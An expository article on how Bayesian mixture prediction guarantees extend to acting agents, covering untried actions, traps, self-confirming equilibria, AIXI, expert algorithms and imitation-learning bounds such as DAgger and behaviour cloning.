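# From prediction to action: extending Bayesian mixture guarantees to agents that shape their own data

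## Prediction with a weighted mixture, and what changes when outputs are actions

A Bayesian mixture is a method for predicting a sequence of observations whose generating process is unknown. The forecaster lists candidate processes, gives each one a weight, averages their predictions using those weights, and shifts weight towards the candidates that predicted well. If the true process is on the list, the total prediction error over all time is finite and has an upper bound given by a one-line formula. This guarantee applies to forecasters who only observe. An agent that acts, such as a robot or a trading program, influences what it observes next, and much of what made the guarantee useful no longer holds. Economists and AI theorists have studied since the 1970s how much of the guarantee can be preserved for agents that act.

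### The bound for a forecaster who only watches

A *hypothesis* is a full probabilistic model of what the learner will observe. For every finite sequence x₁…xₙ it supplies the probability that the data begin that way, and therefore the probability of each next symbol given the past. Take a finite or countable list of hypotheses and give each hypothesis ν a *prior weight* w(ν) > 0, its weight before any data, so that the weights sum to 1. The mixture, usually written ξ, is the weighted average

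ξ(x₁…xₙ) = Σ w(ν) · ν(x₁…xₙ).

As data arrive, Bayes' rule turns prior weights into *posterior weights*. Each hypothesis's posterior weight is its prior weight multiplied by the probability it assigned to the data so far, rescaled so that the weights sum to 1. The mixture's next prediction is the average of the hypotheses' next predictions under the posterior weights.

Suppose a machine prints 0s and 1s, and our two hypotheses are that it is fair and that it prints a 1 nine times in ten. With prior weight 1/2 on each, the mixture initially assigns probability 0.7 to a 1. After three 1s in a row, the biased hypothesis has posterior weight 0.85, and the mixture assigns probability 0.84 to another 1.

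*KL divergence* is the usual measure of how wrong such a prediction is. If p gives the true probabilities of the next symbol and q gives the predicted ones, the divergence is Σ p ln(p/q), measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). It is zero only when p and q are equal. If the machine is biased, the first prediction has an error of 0.9 ln(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.3), or about 0.12 nats.

The bound needs one assumption, *realizability*: the true process μ is one of the hypotheses in the mixture. Hutter, in *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction*, traces the result to Ray Solomonoff's work of 1978 and derives it in a few lines. Every term of the sum that defines ξ is non-negative, so dropping all of them except the one for μ can only make it smaller:

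ξ(x₁…xₙ) ≥ w(μ) · μ(x₁…xₙ) for every sequence.

Rearrange and take logarithms, and ln(μ/ξ) is at most ln(1/w(μ)), again for every sequence. Now average over the sequences that μ generates. The left side becomes the KL divergence between μ and ξ over whole sequences. The probability of a sequence is a product of one-step probabilities, and the logarithm of a product is a sum, so this divergence splits into the expected one-step errors:

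expected total error over n steps = E[ln(μ(x₁…xₙ)/ξ(x₁…xₙ))] ≤ ln(1/w(μ)).

The bound does not depend on the length n. If the true hypothesis started with a weight of 1/1000, the expected errors add up to at most 6.9 nats, however many symbols the forecaster sees. Halving the prior weight adds only 0.69 nats to the bound. In the example of the machine, the bound is ln 2, about 0.69 nats, and the first prediction accounts for a sixth of it. The argument does not require independent observations or a process that stays the same over time, and each symbol may depend on the whole past.

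Hutter also turns the limit on total error into a limit on the number of bad predictions. The expected number of steps at which a predicted probability is off by more than ε is at most ln(1/w(μ))/ε², so with a prior weight of 1/1000, the expected number of errors larger than one half is less than 28. The count is even smaller for a deterministic process, and Leike (2016) explains why in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*. If the forecaster always guesses the likeliest symbol and guesses wrong, the actual symbol had probability at most 1/2, so the mixture's probability for the true sequence at least halves. That probability can never fall below the prior weight, so with a prior weight of 1/1000 the forecaster can guess wrong at most nine times.

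Realizability is easier to satisfy with a longer list, and the list can be very long. Solomonoff's list contains every computable process, each with a prior weight of roughly 2 to the power −K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for it. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) records that the total squared error is then below K ln 2 plus a constant, for any computable truth. *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* (2020) gives a weaker guarantee for when the truth is not on the list. The mixture's total loss exceeds that of any hypothesis on the list by at most ln(1/w), where w is that hypothesis's prior weight. But if even the best hypothesis on the list keeps making errors, its total loss grows without limit, and the mixture's may grow with it.

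Real systems also compute the mixture only approximately. A large language model trained to minimise log loss on varied data would, with perfect training, become the mixture over the sources of that data. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, analyse the case where training stops slightly short, leaving an excess log loss of η over the ideal mixture. Averaged over worlds by prior weight, the extra prediction error is only of order η. In one particular world μ it can reach the order of η/w(μ), and no better general bound exists. If η is a tenth of a bit and the prior weight is 1/1000, that term is 100 bits, compared with about 10 for the exact mixture. They show this with a predictor that guesses blindly for a long stretch after a beginning to which the mixture assigns very low probability. This hardly changes the average over all worlds, but in the world where that beginning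 is certain, every blind guess adds to the error.

Good predictions also lead to good decisions, provided the decisions do not affect the data. Betting on the weather meets this condition, since the bet does not change the rain. Hutter states the condition explicitly: "We assume that the action itself does not influence the environment." He considers a forecaster who takes an action at each step, loses between 0 and 1 depending on the action and the symbol that follows, and picks the action with the least expected loss under the mixture. Write D for the total KL error and L for the total loss of someone who knows μ and decides optimally. Decisions based on the mixture lose at most 2D + 2√(LD) more than this. If μ has prior weight 1/1000 and L = 10,000, the excess is at most about 540.

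### The same proof for an agent that acts

Without that condition, the learner and the world take turns. At each step the learner chooses an action and receives a *percept*, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far. A *policy* is a rule that gives the next action, or its probabilities, from the history. An *environment* gives the probabilities of the next percept from the history and the latest action, and a hypothesis is now a model of the environment. The learner's goal is to earn reward, and its *regret* is the reward an optimal policy would have earned in the same environment minus the reward the learner earned. If regret grows in proportion to the number of steps, the learner keeps losing a fixed share of the available reward. Researchers therefore usually count an environment as learned when regret grows more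 slowly than the number of steps, so that the average loss per step tends to zero.

The passive proof carries over almost unchanged. For any fixed policy π and hypothesis ν, the probability of a history is the product of the probabilities with which π chooses each action and the probabilities that ν gives to each percept after that action. The average of these products over the hypotheses, weighted by the prior, is again at least w(μ) times the true probability of the history, for the same reason as before. The policy's factors cancel in the ratio of the true probability to this average. The logarithm of the ratio is therefore the sum of the errors in predicting percepts, each conditional on the action the agent took, and its expected value is at most ln(1/w(μ)).

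The policy can be anything, including one that uses the posterior weights to choose each action. Leike derives a related result about *value*, a policy's expected future reward, with later rewards counting for less. If the true environment has positive prior weight, the mixture's estimate of the value of the agent's own policy converges to the true value with probability 1. This guarantee is *on-policy*, meaning that it covers the actions the agent takes, and there is no *off-policy* counterpart for actions it leaves untried. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes the same limitation for AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent that maximises expected reward under a mixture of all computable environments.

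### Untried actions

For example, suppose an agent has a box with two buttons and considers two hypotheses about it. Button A always gives a reward of 0.5 under both. Button B gives 1 under the "generous" hypothesis, which has a prior weight of 0.1, and 0 under the "barren" hypothesis, which has a prior weight of 0.9. By Bayes' rule, each percept multiplies the ratio of the weights by the ratio of the probabilities that the hypotheses assigned to that percept. The ratio of probabilities is 1 for every press of A, so even a million presses leave the weights at 0.1 and 0.9.

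Suppose the generous hypothesis is true. While the agent presses A, its predictions are perfect, so its on-policy error is zero. But it gives probability 0.1 to a payment that would certainly come if it pressed B. This is an error of ln 10, or 2.3 nats, and it remains at every step. The bound does not count this error because the agent never presses B. One press of B would incur the full error, which equals the bound's total of ln(1/0.1), and would leave the agent certain that the generous hypothesis is true.

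Whether the agent makes that press depends on how it chooses. An agent that looks only at the next reward compares an expected 0.1 from B with 0.5 from A, so it always presses A and has a regret of 0.5 at every step. An agent that plans ahead does better by trying B once if more than eight presses will follow. The trial gives up 0.4 in expected reward but has a one in ten chance of adding 0.5 to the reward at every later step.

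Planning stops helping if a mistake can be permanent. Suppose the barren hypothesis instead says that pressing B breaks the box and ends all reward. Trying B now has a 10% chance of gaining 0.5 per step and a 90% chance of losing 0.5 per step, and a longer horizon increases both amounts in the same proportion. The planner therefore never presses B, whatever its horizon, and its weights never change. This choice is optimal given its beliefs, but if the generous hypothesis is true, the planner forgoes half the available reward forever and never receives a percept that contradicts its beliefs.

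Leike and Hutter prove more generally that if a hypothesis matches the mixture's predictions along one policy, it keeps its posterior weight for as long as the agent follows that policy. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) states that a Bayesian agent can become optimal in the long run without identifying the true environment. The agent's posterior concentrates on environments indistinguishable from the true one, and generally not on the true one alone.

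### Errors that cost more than one step

KL divergence measures error in units of information, which don't convert to harm at a fixed rate. This hardly matters for the passive forecaster, because a bad decision adds at most one unit of loss and the next symbol arrives regardless. When outputs are actions, a single error can cause losses at every later step. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, contrast a driver who gets a new car after every crash with a driver who has only one car.

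The bound offers the second driver little protection. Suppose a manoeuvre has a 2 per cent chance of causing a crash, but the mixture puts the chance at 0.1 per cent. The danger is twenty times what the driver believes, yet the error is only 0.04 nats. An allowance of 6.9 nats permits about 168 such errors, and a driver who attempts the manoeuvre 168 times has a 97 per cent chance of crashing at least once. Each safe attempt also supports the low estimate, so the driver sees no evidence against it until the first crash.

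### Evidence that depends on the learner

A passive forecaster receives the same data whatever it predicts. An agent's data depend on both the environment and the agent's policy, so a different policy would have led to different histories and different errors. The on-policy bound holds for each policy separately, on the histories that policy produces. Low error under one policy is therefore no evidence of low error under another. Cohen and colleagues apply this to the common practice of training a system before deploying it. Once the system's outputs influence the situations it encounters, deployment may no longer resemble training at all.

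Li and Teng analyse only prediction, but their result suggests a further risk for a trained predictor that acts. Its errors may occur in histories that were rare under the training mixture, where they added almost nothing to the average loss, and its actions can lead it into those histories.

Acting also creates a feedback loop in which the posterior weights influence the choice of action, the action determines which percepts can arrive, and the percepts revise the weights. The barren hypothesis about button B survives because its high weight keeps the agent from making the one test that could refute it. The hypothesis only needs to be mistaken for this to happen, though later authors also worry about *malign hypotheses*, which predict well until a deviation would serve some other end.

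### Traps and the two-world argument

In general, no rule for choosing actions can repair all this, and the proof needs only two worlds. A *trap* is a state from which lost long-run value can never be recovered. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, makes this precise by looking at the best value still attainable after each action, in the limit where the distant future counts as much as the present. An action enters a trap if that value is below the maximum in the limit.

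In Kosoy's first world, the agent receives a reward of 1 at each step as long as it takes action a. If it ever takes action b, it enters a trap state, where it receives 0 forever whatever it does. The second world is the same with a and b exchanged. Before its first action, the agent has no evidence about which world it is in. Let p be the probability that it begins with a. Its first action then leads to the trap with probability 1 − p in the first world and p in the second. One of these probabilities is at least one half, so every learner, however much it computes and however it randomises, has expected regret of at least (m − 1)/2 over m steps in at least one of the worlds. This bound is linear in m. Leike gives a version with a heaven and a hell, and credits it to Hutter (2005).

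Realizability holds here, there are only two hypotheses, and there is no noise. The prediction bound also holds. With a prior weight of 1/2 on each world, the agent makes one error of ln 2, about 0.69 nats, when it sees the result of its first action, and it predicts perfectly from then on. The agent then knows which world it is in, but in half the cases it cannot use that knowledge.

Theorems that guarantee low regret must therefore include an assumption that rules out this difficulty. Many assume a *recoverable environment*, in which the effects of any mistake can eventually be undone. Leike's formal definition compares an agent that behaves as badly as possible up to time t, and optimally afterwards, with one that behaves optimally throughout. The environment is recoverable if the difference in the value still available to them shrinks to zero as t grows.

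Others divide time into *episodes*, bounded stretches of interaction. Kosoy points out that the word covers two different assumptions. In some papers the world returns to its starting state after each episode, a true *reset*, as for the driver with the endless supply of cars. In others the world carries on, and only the regret calculation restarts. It compares the learner in each episode with an optimal policy that starts from whatever state the learner's earlier behaviour left behind. A learner that has ruined its environment can then have very little regret, because no policy would do much better from that state.

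Kosoy considers both assumptions unacceptable for tasks such as controlling a spacecraft or performing surgery, unless the learner can train in a sufficiently accurate simulation. Without these assumptions, the learner has to start with some knowledge of which actions are safe. Programmers can try to write that knowledge into the prior, but much of what people know about avoiding disaster is intuitive and hard to formalise. Kosoy instead proposes a *mentor*, a person or policy that can act in the learner's place when the learner cannot tell whether an action is safe.

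## 1974–2005: Self-confirming beliefs and the first mixture agents

Economists met the problem of untried actions while studying how firms set prices. A shop that has always charged the same price knows how many customers buy at that price, but has to guess how many would buy at another. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, considered a seller with Bayesian beliefs about demand who chooses prices to maximise expected profit over an unlimited future, with later profits counting for less. A two-armed bandit is a slot machine with two levers that pay out at unknown rates. *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers* summarises the result by describing the seller's problem as often analogous to this machine, because each price is a lever and the seller has to charge it to learn what it pays. Even a seller who follows the optimal policy may never learn the true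 demand, and can settle permanently on the wrong price.

### A seller who rationally stops too soon

Suppose a seller gets one customer each day. At a price of 3, every customer buys. At a price of 10, each customer buys with probability 1/2 if demand is strong, which earns 5 a day on average, and nobody buys if demand is weak. The seller gives each hypothesis a prior weight of 1/2 and discounts future takings by a factor of 0.9 per day.

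One sale at 10 would prove that demand is strong. Each refusal halves the odds of strong demand, so the weight on strong demand falls from 1/2 to 1/3 after one refusal and to 1/5 after two. Charging 10 for one more day costs the seller 3 minus that day's expected takings. But it might lead to a sale, and the seller would then earn an extra 2 a day from the next day on, worth 18 after discounting.

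| Weight on strong demand | Chance of a sale at 10 | Cost of trying today | Expected future gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.50 | 4.50 |
| 1/3 | 1/6 | 1.33 | 3.00 |
| 1/5 | 1/10 | 2.00 | 1.80 |

After two refusals, another attempt would cost more than it gains, and a third refusal would only make the next attempt less attractive. The optimal seller therefore goes back to a price of 3 and stays there. If demand is in fact strong, the first two customers both refuse with probability 1/4, and the seller then loses 2 a day forever. Every later prediction is correct, because customers buy at 3 as expected, and the weight on weak demand stays at 4/5.

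No choice in this example is irreversible, unlike pressing the button that might break the box. The seller could test the high price again on any day, but the test always looks like a bad investment. Patience lowers the risk of giving up on the high price when demand is strong, but doesn't remove it. If each day counts 0.99 times as much as the day before, the seller gives up only after six refusals in a row, which happens with probability 1/64 when demand is strong.

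The problem is worse when buyers think ahead. In *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers*, a buyer can reject an offer to influence what the seller believes, and the seller often does best by posting prices that reveal nothing useful.

### Beliefs that no observation contradicts

Game theorists usually study Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others' actual strategies, including what they would do in situations that never arise. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) defines a weaker condition. Each player's strategy is a best response to that player's beliefs about the others, and those beliefs must be correct along the path of play but may be wrong off it. However often the players repeat the game, none of them sees anything that contradicts their beliefs. The seller who has given up on the high price is a one-player example,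 with accurate on-policy predictions and a false off-policy belief.

Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, call an objectively false belief a "superstition" and give an example in which policy does sometimes vary in the data. An investor has two units to place in two countries, both of which normally grant foreign investors a monopoly. Each unit yields 1 for the country and 2 for the investor under monopoly, but would yield 3 for the country and 1 for the investor under competition. Occasionally one government refuses to grant a monopoly, though never both at once, and the investor puts both units into the other country.

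An international agency that sets policy for both countries studies the record. Countries without monopolies received no investment, so their total welfare was 0, while those with monopolies had a welfare of at least 3. The agency concludes that monopolies are essential and keeps them. But if neither country granted one, the investor would still invest in both, and welfare would be 4 per country. This case is not in the record, because at least one country always granted a monopoly. Even if each government refused independently 10 per cent of the time, both would refuse only 1 per cent of the time, so the agency would learn slowly.

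Fudenberg and Levine contrast a superstition that prevents a good policy with the error that the economist Robert Lucas criticised, in which a false belief leads a government to try something new. For example, suppose a ruler takes 1 of the 4 units of corn in a peasant's field in peacetime and all 4 in wartime. War is as likely as peace, so the peasant expects to keep 1.5 units and plants the seed rather than eating it, which would provide only 1 unit. An econometrician sees that high taxes bring in 4 units and low taxes bring in 1, and recommends high taxes always. The peasant then stops planting and revenue falls to zero. The ruler can see this mistake in the lost revenue, but the superstition produces no such evidence because the good policy is never tried.

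Experimentation can break some self-confirming equilibria, but not all. Very impatient players do not experiment. Patient players try enough alternatives to correct false beliefs about what happens one step off the equilibrium path, but Fudenberg and Levine note that superstitions about play two or more steps off it can survive even as players become extremely patient. For a Bayesian who believes the world is stationary, the value of further experiments also falls towards zero as evidence accumulates, as it does for the seller who stops experimenting.

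### AIXI and the mixture agent's two guarantees

Hutter's AIXI extends this kind of planning from prices to any computable environment. Its mixture ξ sets prior weights by program length, as Solomonoff's does. Write a for actions, e for percepts and r for the rewards they contain. At time t, with a planning horizon of m, AIXI takes the action aₜ that attains the maximum in

max over aₜ Σ over eₜ … max over aₘ Σ over eₘ of (rₜ + … + rₘ) · ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ).

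The agent plans backwards from the last step. For every history that could precede that step, it finds the action with the highest expected reward. It then assumes it will take that action and solves the step before, and so on back to the present. Because the posterior weights change along each imagined history, an action's value includes the value of the information it would bring. The same formula defines a mixture agent for any smaller list of hypotheses.

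Hutter proved two positive results about such agents: the convergence of on-policy predictions, already described, and a result about reward. Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Universal Learning of Repeated Matrix Games*, state the second result in terms of a *self-optimizing* policy ρ, one whose average loss per step approaches the best possible average in every environment in the class. If such a policy exists, the mixture agent's average loss also approaches the best possible, even if ρ is unknown.

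The argument is short for an agent that plans over all T steps of its life. Let gap(ν, π) be the average reward per step that policy π gives up in environment ν compared with the optimal policy for ν. The mixture agent maximises expected reward under the mixture, so no policy has a smaller weighted average gap. Its weighted average is therefore at most that of ρ, which tends to zero as T grows. No gap is negative, so the true environment's term cannot exceed the whole sum:

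w(μ) · gap(μ, mixture agent) ≤ Σ w(ν) · gap(ν, ρ) → 0.

The prediction bound also came from dropping non-negative terms, but it grows with the logarithm of 1/w(μ), whereas this one grows with 1/w(μ) itself. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the prior weight w(μ) is 1/1000 and the weighted average gap of ρ is 0.001, the inequality is uninformative because it allows a gap of 1, which is already the largest possible.

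This theorem is compatible with Rothschild's result because the planning horizon grows. A seller who expects a thousand customers and does not discount would stop after the ninth refusal, with a 1 in 512 chance of abandoning a strong market. That chance and the average loss per customer both tend to zero as the number of customers increases. With a fixed discount rate, both stay above zero.

The theorem covers prediction tasks, where decisions do not affect the data, and ergodic Markov decision processes. In a Markov decision process, the next percept depends only on the latest observation and action. If the process is ergodic, the agent can always return to any state it has left, so a policy that explores less and less often can learn each action's effects while the average reward it loses to exploration shrinks to zero. A bandit is the simplest case, with a single state.

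Poland and Hutter consider games in which each player has two possible moves, and use a mixture over opponents whose next move depends only on the last pair of moves. With a uniform prior over these opponents, the predicted probability of a move is (N + 1)/(M + 2), where N is the number of times that move has followed the current pair and M is the number of times the pair has occurred. The class includes some non-ergodic opponents, but they have prior probability zero, and the mixture agent is still asymptotically optimal against all the ergodic ones.

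Because of traps, no single ρ can do well in both of Kosoy's two worlds, so a class that contains both fails the theorem's condition. AIXI's class contains every computable environment, including these two, so the second guarantee does not cover AIXI. Adding hypotheses to a class makes realizability easier to satisfy but makes a self-optimizing policy less likely to exist.

A mixture agent with limited computing power can face a version of the seller's problem. Poland and Hutter simulated an agent that plans eight moves ahead in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where two players each choose to cooperate or defect in every round. Both get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. The agent soon learned to cooperate with a tit-for-tat opponent, which cooperates first and then copies the agent's previous move. It never learned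 to cooperate with an opponent that cooperates only after three cooperative moves in a row, even though the simulation encouraged exploration by having the agent assume that untried combinations of moves might yield 16. To find that three such moves are worth trying, the agent must consider a sequence of events it thinks is improbable and plan far enough past it for the rewards to add up. The computation needed grows exponentially with the number of cooperative moves the opponent requires.

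### Why ordinary regret misleads

Expert algorithms do not assume realizability. The learner has a list of *experts*, which are policies that recommend actions, instead of hypotheses about the environment. A master algorithm chooses whose advice to follow, and its regret is its total loss minus that of the best expert in hindsight. In prediction tasks, such algorithms achieve low regret on any data, even data that an adversary chooses.

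Comparing a learner with the best expert becomes unfair when actions affect later losses. Poland and Hutter describe an environment with two actions, 0 and 1, and two experts, one that always recommends 0 and one that always recommends 1. The learner loses nothing as long as it repeats its first action, but once it switches, it loses 1 in every later round whatever it does. Any sensible learner eventually tries both actions and so incurs these losses, while a learner that followed either expert from the start would lose nothing.

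Poland and Hutter instead compare the learner with what an expert could achieve from the learner's actual situation. After 0, 0, 1, both experts would also lose 1 per round, so the learner has no further regret. The learner can meet this standard because it no longer counts the damage already done, which is why Kosoy objects to restarting the regret calculation in each episode. The change also limits what the learner can infer. Once it has played 0, it needs to know how expert 1 would do after a 0, so learning that expert 1 would have lost nothing by playing 1 from the start doesn't help. Poland and Hutter therefore use only the losses of the expert currently in control.

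Even this standard fails if the learner judges experts one round at a time. Over 1,000 rounds against tit for tat, a player who always cooperates earns 3,000, while one who always defects earns 4 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for a total of 1,003. Yet in any single round, defecting earns 1 more than cooperating, whatever the opponent does. Measured against the opponent's actual moves, the cooperator therefore has a regret of 1,000 and the defector has none, so an ordinary expert algorithm learns to defect.

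De Farias and Megiddo recognised this problem in 2004 and proposed a strategic experts algorithm, which leaves an expert in control long enough for the environment to respond. Poland and Hutter (2005) report in *Master Algorithms for Active Experts Problems based on Increasing Loss Values* that the algorithm performs well in the long run with a finite list of experts, but that De Farias and Megiddo gave no rate of convergence.

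### Follow or Explore

Poland and Hutter's own algorithm, Follow or Explore, supplies a rate. For n experts with equal prior weights, it does the following in its round number τ:

1. It decides at random whether to explore, with probability τ^(−1/4), or to follow. In round 16 it explores half the time, and in round 10,000 one time in ten.
2. If it explores, it picks an expert uniformly at random. If it follows, it multiplies each expert's estimated past loss by a learning rate of τ^(−3/4), subtracts a random number from each result, and picks the expert with the lowest score. The random numbers keep an adversary from predicting the choice.
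3. It gives that expert control for a commitment period of τ^(1/8) steps, rounded down.
4. After exploring, it divides the loss it observed by the probability of having explored that expert, and adds the result to the expert's estimated loss. After following, it leaves all the estimates unchanged.

With two experts in round 16, the chance of exploring a particular expert is 1/4, so the algorithm records an observed loss of 1 as 4. It records nothing the other three times in four, so each estimate is correct on average. The commitment period is one step until round 256, when it becomes two. It reaches three steps in round 6,561 and ten in round 100 million. Two steps are enough to show that cooperating with tit for tat reduces loss, and because the periods grow without limit, the algorithm eventually allows for slower responses too.

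If every loss lies between 0 and 1, then after T steps the algorithm's average loss exceeds that of any of the n experts by at most a term of order n²T^(−1/10). Reducing this term by a factor of ten takes ten billion times as many steps. With two experts and a hidden constant of 1, the term would fall to 0.01 after about 10²⁶ steps. The corresponding bound for a mixture that only predicts, with a prior weight of 1/2 on the truth, falls to 0.01 after about 28,000 steps.

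Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Defensive Universal Learning with Experts*, extend the algorithm to an infinite list of experts, including all programs. Unlikely experts join late, because an expert with prior weight w may not take control before round w^(−16). After T rounds, the excess total loss is of order (1/w)²² + ln(1/w)·T^(9/10). An expert with a prior weight of 1/1000 waits 10⁴⁸ rounds to join, and the first term is 10⁶⁶. They show that the average excess can shrink almost as fast as T^(−1/3), but only with an even larger power of 1/w. They accept that such bounds are irrelevant in practice except for short lists of experts, and they expect the algorithm to be too slow in most cases because it spends so much time on experts already known to be bad.

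The guarantee still compares each expert from the learner's actual situation. It also guarantees good performance in absolute terms if some computable strategy can reach the ideal sequence of states within a fixed number of steps, wherever the learner has ended up. Permanent traps violate that condition, and so do some traps that can be escaped. In one of Poland and Hutter's examples, a learner that curses once falls into hell. From there at time t, it can return to heaven by praying for t steps in a row. Follow or Explore explores far more often than once in t steps, so it almost surely ends up in hell for good.

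Less exploration is not always better, though. In the game of chicken, each player does best by defecting while the other cooperates, and both get nothing if both defect. When the opponent cooperates only after three defections in a row, Follow or Explore keeps defecting and wins, while the mixture agent gives in too early. When the two algorithms play each other, the mixture agent usually learns to defect first, and Follow or Explore then cooperates. Based on these results, Poland and Hutter doubt that any balance between exploring and exploiting is best in every environment.

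## 2010–2025: Small errors that compound when a predictor imitates

A learner can avoid exploring by copying a competent mentor. The simplest way is *behaviour cloning*, which treats imitation as a prediction problem. An engineer records the states a mentor encounters and the action the mentor takes in each, fits a predictor to those records, and has the machine take whatever action the predictor outputs. A state is everything about the current situation that affects what happens next, including, for a car, its position and speed. Engineers have used the method for self-driving vehicles since the late 1980s. Like a self-driving vehicle, a language model that learns from human text and then writes its own affects its later inputs, because each word it produces becomes part of the input for the next.

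While the mentor acts, the predictor is a passive forecaster. Once the predictor acts, its own mistakes help determine which states it meets.

### One slip can cost the rest of the episode

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) bounds how much worse an imitator can do than its mentor. Suppose the mentor acts for an episode of T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and let ε be the average probability per step that the imitator would have acted differently. When the imitator acts instead, its expected total cost can exceed the mentor's by as much as T²ε, but no more.

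The upper bound is easy to derive for a mentor who always takes the same action in the same state. Until the first disagreement, the imitator meets the same states as the mentor. The chance of a disagreement during the episode is at most the sum of the T error rates, which is Tε. After a disagreement, the imitator may be in a state that the records don't contain, so nothing limits its errors there. But it can lose at most 1 per step, and so at most T in total. Multiplying the chance of a disagreement by the largest possible loss gives the bound Tε × T = T²ε.

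Suppose ε = 0.001 and T = 1000. The imitator makes an average of one mistake per episode on the mentor's states, but the bound allows an extra loss of 1000. No policy could lose more than that in 1000 steps, so the bound guarantees nothing.

The actual loss depends on where the mistakes occur and what happens afterwards. Over 1000-step episodes, a car that has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of leaving the road at each step, and stays in the ditch once it does, leaves the road in 63 per cent of episodes and spends an average of 368 steps per episode in the ditch. An imitator that always errs at the first step but would make no other mistake on the mentor's states has the same error rate of 0.001, but it can lose all 1000 steps.

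Mistakes can compound even when later mistakes sometimes cancel them. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite a formula from Kääriäinen for the expected number of mistakes in such a case:

T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1))/(4ε) + 1/2.

Copying a bit repeatedly gives this formula. The predictor should output the original bit at every step, but it sees only its own last output, which it flips with probability ε when copying it. With the same numbers as before, it outputs the wrong bit about 284 times. If someone corrected its input after every step, it would make one mistake.

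### DAgger: learning from the states the imitator reaches

The natural remedy is to train the imitator on the states it actually reaches. Ross and Bagnell's *forward training* algorithm trains a separate policy for each step, using the states that the earlier policies lead to. An episode of 1000 steps therefore needs 1000 policies, trained in order. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), produces a single policy instead:

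1. The mentor acts for some episodes, and the learner fits a policy to the recorded states and actions.
2. The learner's current policy acts for some episodes and records the states it reaches. In some versions, the mentor takes a share of the actions in early rounds.
3. The mentor labels each of those states with the action the mentor would have taken there.
4. The learner adds the labelled states to all the earlier data and fits a new policy to the whole collection.
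5. After repeating steps 2 to 4 many times, the learner keeps the policy that performs best in a validation test.

The improved bound assumes that a single wrong action adds at most u to the total cost if the mentor takes control from the next step on. Under this assumption, Ross and colleagues prove that if a policy disagrees with the mentor at an average rate of ε on the states *the policy itself* reaches, its expected cost exceeds the mentor's by at most uTε.

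This follows from comparing an episode in which the mentor takes over from the policy after t steps with one in which the mentor takes over a step earlier. Only one decision changes, and this adds at most u to the total cost if the policy disagrees with the mentor. Summing the T comparisons, from the mentor acting throughout to the policy acting throughout, bounds the extra cost by uTε. If ε = 0.001, T = 1000 and u = 5, the extra cost is at most 5.

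The bound is therefore of order Tε only if u does not keep growing with episode length. This requires a stronger form of recoverability, in which the mentor can undo a mistake quickly. If a crash ruins the rest of the episode, u is about T and the bound is T²ε again. The mentor's skill matters too, since a rally driver can recover from a skid that most drivers could not.

The learner also needs a policy with a small ε on its own states. Ross and colleagues obtain one by treating DAgger as an expert algorithm, with one loss per round. Poland and Hutter's learner could observe only the losses of the expert in control, but a mentor's label lets DAgger score every candidate policy on the labelled state. Let ε* be the average loss of the best single policy on the states from all rounds. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to T, at least one of DAgger's policies has a loss on its own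 states of at most ε* plus a term of order 1/T. The proof assumes a bounded, strongly convex loss function and unlimited episodes per round. With a fixed number of episodes per round, the guarantee requires on the order of T² rounds.

The experiments needed far fewer rounds. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, a person demonstrated how to steer a kart around a floating track, and a linear controller learned from the screen image. Behaviour cloning didn't improve with more laps of demonstration, because the laps were nearly identical and rarely showed how to recover from a mistake. With a gradual mixing method from the 2010 paper, the kart still fell off the track about twice per lap after 20 rounds. With DAgger, it stopped falling off after 15 rounds, each of which added about 1000 data points.

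Ross and colleagues also trained an imitator to play Super Mario Bros. by copying a near-optimal planning program. With behaviour cloning, Mario often got stuck against obstacles, because the planner always jumped well before reaching one and the training data therefore had no examples of getting free. With DAgger, the imitator reached such positions during training, received the planner's labels for them, and learned to get free. Mario then travelled about 3000 units per stage, out of a possible 4200 to 4300.

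The gain was smaller in handwriting recognition, where the predicted letter affects only a small part of the next input. Accuracy was 82 per cent when the program read each letter separately, 83.6 per cent when it trained with the correct previous letter as an input, and 85.5 per cent with DAgger.

### When the dependence on T disappears

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that the T²ε bound discards useful information by starting from an error rate per step. An average of one error per thousand steps could mean one error in every episode, or many errors in a few episodes. The first pattern is far worse if a single error can ruin an episode.

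A learner can start with a finite list of deterministic policies that includes the mentor's and discard every policy that disagrees with any recorded action. A policy that departs from the mentor in a fraction p of episodes remains on the list after n recorded episodes with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, wherever in the episode the departures occur. With 1000 policies and 1000 recorded episodes, there is at least a 95 per cent chance that every remaining policy departs from the mentor in no more than 1 per cent of episodes. If T = 1000, the extra cost is then at most 10.

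Foster and colleagues prove a similar result for behaviour cloning with the *log loss*, the sum of ln(1/p) over the recorded actions, where p is the probability the policy gave to each action. Minimising this loss selects the policy that would have the largest posterior weight if all policies started with equal prior weights. Let N be the number of policies and R the largest total reward possible in an episode. For a deterministic mentor, with probability at least 1 − δ, the imitator earns at most

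8R · ln(2N/δ)/n

less than the mentor. The number of steps does not appear. If R stays fixed as episodes get longer, so does the bound. If each step can earn up to 1, then R = T and the bound grows in proportion to T, where the older analysis gave T².

The result requires realizability and independent episodes. It also requires that ln N not grow with T, which usually means using the same policy, or at least the same parameters, at every step. With a separate policy for each step, ln N grows in proportion to T, and the quadratic dependence on T returns when the reward at each step can be as high as 1. DAgger can still help in that case.

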